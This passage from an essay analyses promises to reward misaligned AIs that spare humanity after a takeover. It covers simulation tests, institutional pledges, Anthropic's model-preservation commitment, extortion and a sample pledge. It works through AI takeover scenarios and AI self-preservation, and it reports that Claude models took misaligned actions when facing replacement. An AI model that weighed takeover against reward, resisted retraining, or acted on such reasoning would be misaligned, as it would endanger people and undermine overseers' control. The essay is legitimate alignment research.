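Researchers could test promises by teaching one copy of a model that successful civilizations reward AIs for sparing people, teaching another copy that they don't, and comparing how the two behave in simulated takeovers. A difference would show that the model can respond to distant incentives. It wouldn't show that a much more capable AI would believe an actual promise, because the researchers would have trained the belief into the model.

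Whether a promise works also depends on what the AI wants from a reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an instrumental kind of reward-seeking, in which a model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. An AI that plans this way could in principle accept ten planets, because planets would serve its goal. But the paper suggests that current reward-seeking is probably not of this kind. An AI that only wants a high score on its present task has no use for planets. The simulators would have to promise it a high score instead, and it would have to care about their score as much as the one it was trained on.

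An AI that responds to distant incentives could also be more dangerous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests, in what it calls a speculative possibility, that some AIs might help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to win and then reward them. A misaligned AI could deliver that reward in the same world, perhaps within a few years, while surviving humans could deliver theirs only in some other world. So making AIs more responsive to promises might leave people worse off unless the AIs also came to trust human promises more than those of other AIs.

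### Promising compared with working on alignment

Even a perfectly binding promise helps only if some civilization aligns its AI. But some survivors might give up resources out of kindness without having promised anything. Shlegeris read Matolcsi's post as pointing out that what people do later might affect whether a misaligned AI kills us, not as asking people to do anything very different now.

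A short promise, though, takes little time away from other work. Suppose again that a survival-focused person values a rescued world at 0.8, puts the chance of rescue at 30 percent and gives alignment a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose also that a year of her alignment work, about 2,000 hours, raises alignment's chance of success by one in 10 million. An hour spent writing a promise would then be worth as much as an hour of alignment work if it raised the chance of rescue by about one in 10 billion. A year spent campaigning for promises would have to raise the chance of rescue by about one in 5 million to match a year of alignment work.

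Spending an hour on a promise might be worthwhile even if the promise almost certainly has no effect. The case for spending a year is much weaker, because later promises add less evidence once an AI has read thousands of them, and because the survivors' own choices matter more than anything people write now. These numbers also leave out any harm from promising. If a promise were even slightly more likely to make things worse than to help, through blackmail for example, she should not write it.

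For a resource-focused person who values a rescued world at 10⁻⁸, an hour spent making promises would have to raise the chance of rescue by one percentage point to match an hour of alignment work. A year of campaigning couldn't match a year of alignment work even if it made rescue certain.

Greenblatt saw some value in people making clear what they would be likely to pay for, since this would help AIs predict them and might persuade an AI that killing people was a bad idea. People could do this by publicly describing their intentions, without committing to anything. Faville thought that working out insurance schemes was neither very important nor urgent for people today, but that understanding how acausal bargains work more generally could be both. That understanding would also help people judge which promises are safe to make.

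## What an institutional pledge would need, and its dangers

Matolcsi's promise depends on him being alive after a success, and it covers only what he owns then. A laboratory, foundation or government could outlast the people who run it and might control far more. It could also do more harm with a careless promise, because it would be giving away things that belong partly to other people.

### Four forms of pledge

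An institution that wanted to make rescue more likely could promise to reconsider the idea after humanity succeeds at alignment. It could go further and earmark a share of the resources it controls by then, or write a duty to fund rescues into its charter. It could also keep records, such as copies of its AI models, that would help people work out later which AIs deserved a reward and what they wanted.

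The table rates each form of pledge on four criteria. Credibility is the chance that whoever is in charge after a success will honor the pledge. Legibility is how easily an AI could find, understand and check the pledge. Revocability is how easily people could cancel it. Easy cancellation protects them from a mistake but gives an AI less reason to rely on the pledge. Cost covers both present spending and what the institution gives up later.

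| Form of pledge | Credibility | Legibility to an AI | Revocability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to reconsider | High, because it asks for so little | Easy to read, but names no reward | Complete | Almost nothing |
| Earmarked share | Uncertain, because the institution doesn't own the resources yet | Clear about the amount, with nothing to inspect | High, since a later board could drop it | Nothing now, a tiny share later |
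| Charter clause | Higher, if someone can enforce it | Clear wording, but successors may interpret it differently | Low | Legal work now, and possibly a large loss later if the terms are wrong |
| Preserved records | High, because outsiders could inspect them today | Shows that the records exist, not that anyone will pay | Easy to stop, but nobody can restore deleted records | Storage |

The main obstacle to an earmark is the difficulty of committing resources that nobody owns yet. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an escrow agent can't hold galaxies that nobody has claimed. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, discusses this obstacle in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), but its analysis concerns deals between people or states,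 not pledges to AIs.

Much therefore depends on how people divide up space. If governments auction it, a foundation can save money now and buy a share later. The radio spectrum is a precedent. People treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke, but US auctions have since raised tens of billions of dollars. If governments instead give every citizen an equal share, the foundation gets nothing, and only its members would have shares to give. If the law forbids anyone to own or trade space resources, the foundation could only promise to use its political influence.

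Writing a pledge into an institution's charter makes it harder to drop, but directors can amend most charters, and nobody in another branch of reality could sue them for doing so. Forethought describes a stronger mechanism, an AI system that enforces an agreement even against the interests of whoever built it. That would make a pledge highly credible, but if the pledge's terms were wrong, people might be unable to stop the payments it required.

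### How large a pledge would have to be

By Matolcsi's arithmetic, a year's delay could lose an AI a hundred-millionth of the universe, which is what 80 people would own if everyone had an equal share. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he added that the number of people needed would be somewhat higher, because alignment may have less than a 50% chance of succeeding and the deal should leave the AI clearly better off.

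The price formula gives the number of shares needed to break even as 80 × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of worlds that succeed. Few donors would give away everything they owned, so the last column is based on each giving 1 percent.

| Share of worlds that succeed | Full shares needed | Donors needed at 1 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 720 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,920 | 792,000 |
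| 1 in 1,000 | about 80,000 | about 8 million |
| 1 in a million | about 80 million | everyone alive |

Matolcsi believed that enough people cared about survival to supply one ten-millionth of the universe quite easily. That is 800 shares, close to the payment Greenblatt had in mind. It would cover the AI's loss from sparing people if at least one world in 11 succeeds, or about one in 100 if the AI loses only a billionth of its resources.

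An institution could replace all these donors only if it owned a large share of the future's resources itself. Suppose one world in ten succeeds. A government that controlled 1 percent of the future's resources would have to set aside 0.009 percent of what it controlled to offer ten times the break-even amount. A foundation that owned a ten-millionth of the universe would have to give away 90 percent of its holdings just to offer the break-even amount.

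### Promises that companies have made to AIs

The nearest real precedent is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), in which the company promised to preserve its Claude models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *On model weight preservation*, the promise covers all publicly released models, and all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made the promise partly for safety, because in tests the prospect of replacement had motivated some Claude models to take misaligned actions when they had no other recourse.

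Anthropic also promised to interview models about their own retirement. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* reports having seen no other AI laboratory go this far. *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but doubts that it does much for the models directly.

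Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models isn't an acausal pledge, because Anthropic built those AIs and can observe them, doesn't ask them to spare anyone, and offers them no share of the universe. The promise could still support a later pledge, because people can't reward an AI they have deleted. But it may leave out some of the AIs that matter most. If training changes a model's goals before release, the version with the old goals exists only as an intermediate copy, which the promise wouldn't cover. The promise could also lapse if the company closes, and a rescue payment might not be due for thousands of years.

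Anthropic could probably also withdraw its promise to keep old models. The company distinguishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, from the framework it uses to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. The promise, which Anthropic presents as its own initiative, looks more like the voluntary policy.

Some people have suggested a broader agreement, in which humanity promises that if it keeps control of the future, it will honor the wishes of misaligned AIs that did no serious damage. For example, a model that only wanted to write strange code all day could then do so. But developers sometimes deceive models to test them, so a model can't easily tell a real promise from a test. Developers could agree on a password that they use only when they are telling the truth. They would have to use it sparingly, though, and a model that asked for it and didn't get it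 would have reason to suspect a test.

### Committing early

Forethought argues for early agreements by analogy with insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Forethought applies this to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast. In one example, two great powers have equal chances of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values resources by order of magnitude, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each.

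The possible gain shrinks as the powers learn who is likely to win. At even odds, 98 percent of the resources remain after each side gets the least it would accept. Once one side has a 99 percent chance of winning, only about 9 percent remain.

A rescue pledge is urgent for the same reason, since a person who cares only about her own world has nothing left to insure once that world succeeds. But an early pledge secures much less than an early treaty would, because distant civilizations, unlike the two powers, can't inspect each other or retaliate against small violations.

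The main argument against pledging quickly is that people may sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people faced very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that pledged part of the universe to AIs today could make a similar mistake on behalf of people who haven't been born yet.

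Forethought proposes limiting early deals instead of banning them. A society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, for instance at 10 percent, or require a review after a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel a badly conceived deal.

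Rescue pledges can include strict safeguards because they need so few resources. Suppose one world in ten succeeds and the survivors have pledged a millionth of their resources, which is about 11 times what AIs would need to break even on sparing people. If later reviewers canceled 80 percent of such pledges, the rest would still give AIs about twice what they lose by sparing people.

But reviewers would need a rule about which reasons count, or they could cancel every pledge as soon as the people who made it were safe. Forethought distinguishes mistakes in the original reasoning from regret about how things turned out. By that standard, a successful civilization could cancel its pledge if it discovered that the payments invited blackmail, but not merely because it turned out not to need rescuing, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down can't reclaim her premiums.

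### Rewarding takeover

If people reward AIs that take over and spare their makers, an AI might take over to earn the reward. The danger is small if the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, because a takeover already offers it nearly the whole universe and a pledge might add only a ten-millionth more. An AI with modest goals is more worrying, since ten planets or guaranteed survival might be all it wants.

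Matolcsi anticipated this problem. His terms for AIs that want only to survive or finish a limited task include a rule for AIs that never take over.

| What the AI does in the simulation | Its chance of surviving or finishing its task |
|---|---|
| Could have schemed, but lets people train it to share their goals | 100 percent, or something better |
| Takes over, then hands power to an AI aligned with humanity | 100 percent |
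| Takes over and leaves people alive and free | 50 percent |
| Takes over and harms people unnecessarily | At most 25 percent |

An AI that accepts training loses its original goals, so the original AI would no longer exist to receive a reward. The simulators would therefore save a copy before training changed its goals and revive that copy outside the simulation.

Suppose an AI wants only to survive in its present form. It thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being in a simulation, and that an attempted takeover would succeed 20 percent of the time. If nobody offers rewards, an attempt gives it a 10 percent chance of survival, because a takeover helps only if the world is real. If simulators reward only AIs that take over and then hand over power, an attempt gives it a 20 percent chance and accepting training gives it no chance. Under Matolcsi's rule, accepting training gives it at least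 a 50 percent chance, and close to 100 percent if people in the real world would save and revive it too.

The rule does much less to deter an AI that wants as many resources as possible. If its world is real, a 20 percent chance of taking over is worth about a fifth of the universe to it, and people would have to offer roughly that much for its cooperation. In a footnote, Matolcsi says people should pay AIs that work for them "in planets or even Universe-percentages" after a success. Even a few percent of the universe would be a far larger commitment than paying for rescues.

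It would also be hard to tell which AIs had earned the reward. An AI that chose not to scheme may look just like one that never thought of it. Matolcsi assumes that the simulators will have superintelligent help in judging this, but present-day laboratories have no such help.

Greenblatt doubted that people could get an AI with modest goals to hand over the universe. Other civilizations could simulate the same AI and offer it similar terms, and the competition would force them all to offer more. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of his plan would probably fail. The rule about accepting training has a better chance of working, because people can reward such an AI in the real world without outbidding anyone for a universe that it has already conquered.

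### Extortion and races to commit

To trade for rescues, a surviving civilization would have to study misaligned AIs, perhaps by simulating them. Some of those AIs might guess that someone was watching, and one could threaten to simulate its watchers in its own world and torture the copies unless they started making paperclips. Switching it off wouldn't help, because AIs like it would exist in other branches and could carry out the threat there. If the watchers gave in, it could keep demanding more until they had agreed to stop having children and turn everything they own into paperclips. A public pledge to trade with AIs in other worlds might invite such threats by showing who is willing to bargain.

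The usual defense is to commit never to give in, before examining any AI that might make a threat. An AI that can predict this gains nothing by threatening. But the AI can also commit early to carrying out its threats, whatever anyone else has promised. If both sides have committed, neither can back down and both suffer. This is called a commitment race, because each side seems to gain by committing first.

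According to an argument from April 2025, such races are solvable and nobody has to hurry. A civilization should commit before it looks at what the other side has committed to, but it can think for almost as long as it likes first. It also need not fear agents so simple that their commitments are obvious without looking, because they would be too stupid to have any power.

The argument also replaces all-or-nothing threats with graded ones. Suppose two parties are dividing a pie, and each decides without looking that it will take 51 percent. Under the proposed rule, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 percent each, so a small disagreement destroys only 6 percent of the pie.

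The extra half point penalizes greed. If one party demands 70 percent and the other demands 51, the greedier party would keep 49 percent without the extra half point. With it, that party keeps only 28 percent and the other keeps 9. The same rule can destroy most or all of the pie when both parties demand too much. If both demand 60 percent, each keeps 20, and if both demand two-thirds, neither keeps anything.

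So the solution works only if each side guesses well what the other will demand. Its author expected superintelligences to do this, but by April 13 was less certain and gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and no longer claimed that acausal threats were easy to resist, only that a small overlap between two commitments need not turn into a disaster.

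Civilizations might also protect themselves from extortion by settling on shared norms, such as refusing certain kinds of trade. Extortion would then achieve very little. But if most civilizations lose control to their AIs, misaligned AIs may have the most influence over those norms.

Even before it solves this problem, an institution can state that it will never give up resources in response to a threat, and it can avoid promising a specific reward to any AI that meets a formula. It should also take care that its own offer isn't a threat, which is partly why Matolcsi wants even uncooperative AIs to end up glad that they existed.

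### The people inside the simulations

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes creating whole societies to run a test. A million simulated Earths with 8 billion people each would contain 8 quadrillion people. If one life in a thousand involved suffering that nothing could make up for, the test would create 8 trillion such lives.

Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the simulators create should eventually be happy to have been created. He would prefer simulated humans and animals that behave normally but feel nothing, or consenting actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he would create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He concedes that not everyone thinks every harm can be compensated. Someone who thinks severe suffering can't be compensated would have to reject any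 simulation that includes it, however good the afterlife.

A harder problem is that the simulators have to risk creating AIs that can suffer. If they created only AIs that felt nothing, a conscious AI in the real world would know that its world was real and would have no reason to cooperate. But Matolcsi would refuse to create an AI that is constantly miserable but doesn't want to die because it still wants to fill the universe with paperclips. A real AI in that condition could then work out that it wasn't in a simulation and kill everyone. He considers such an AI unlikely and thinks the moral rule matters more than preventing this.

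Matolcsi is less sure about tampering with a simulated AI's thoughts. Simulators could make the AI conclude that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment, so that a real AI that reached the same conclusion couldn't trust it. He doubts whether simulators would have the right to do this to a mind they had created, and thinks his other methods would probably be enough.

Greenblatt suggested avoiding these problems by predicting AIs without simulating them. This would be enough for AIs that reason evidentially or updatelessly, but not for the others Matolcsi hoped to persuade. He wasn't sure that anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without creating a mind that had experiences.

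### A sample pledge

A laboratory that took all this into account might publish something like the following:

> If humanity keeps control of its future, we will set aside one ten-thousandth of our share of its resources for AIs, in this world or others, that could have destroyed their makers but left them alive and free. An AI that lets its makers correct its goals will receive at least as much as one that takes over. We will pay nothing in response to a threat, and we will not create conscious beings to test AIs. We will keep copies of our models from every stage of training. Before we pay, an independent panel must agree that paying is safe. The panel may cancel this pledge because our reasoning was mistaken, but not because we are no longer in danger.

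The pledge's credibility depends heavily on how much the laboratory ends up owning. If the laboratory controls 1 percent of the future's resources, it is offering a millionth of the total, which leaves plenty of room for the panel to cancel some pledges. If it controls only a ten-thousandth, it is offering a hundred-millionth, and when one world in ten succeeds, it would take nine such laboratories to cover a year's delay. An AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that the laboratory gave up almost nothing to make.

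The sample pledge is easy to read, but an AI couldn't be sure what would satisfy it. One commenter under Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI could move everyone to a small space station, take the Earth apart, and turn another planet into a new Earth a few thousand years later. Its wording leaves unclear whether those people would count as "alive and free." A longer pledge could settle this case, but each added detail would be another chance to promise the wrong thing.

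Before a success, the laboratory could withdraw the pledge at any time. Afterwards, the panel would decide whether to withdraw it. This protects later generations from a mistake but relies on the panel to follow its instructions. Panel members who owned shares in the laboratory would profit from finding a mistake in the reasoning.

A promise not to create conscious beings would effectively rule out Matolcsi's simulations, because nobody can guarantee that a simulated AI feels nothing. The offer would then appeal mainly to AIs willing to trade with a civilization they will never meet. To appeal to other AIs, a laboratory would have to accept some risk of creating minds that suffer.

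The only immediate expense is storage. Copies from every stage of training would take up far more space than finished models alone, though the laboratory could save space by keeping only those made before and after major changes. It could start saving copies now, without promising any reward. If it doesn't, a later generation that wants to reward an AI for letting people change its goals may have no copy of it.
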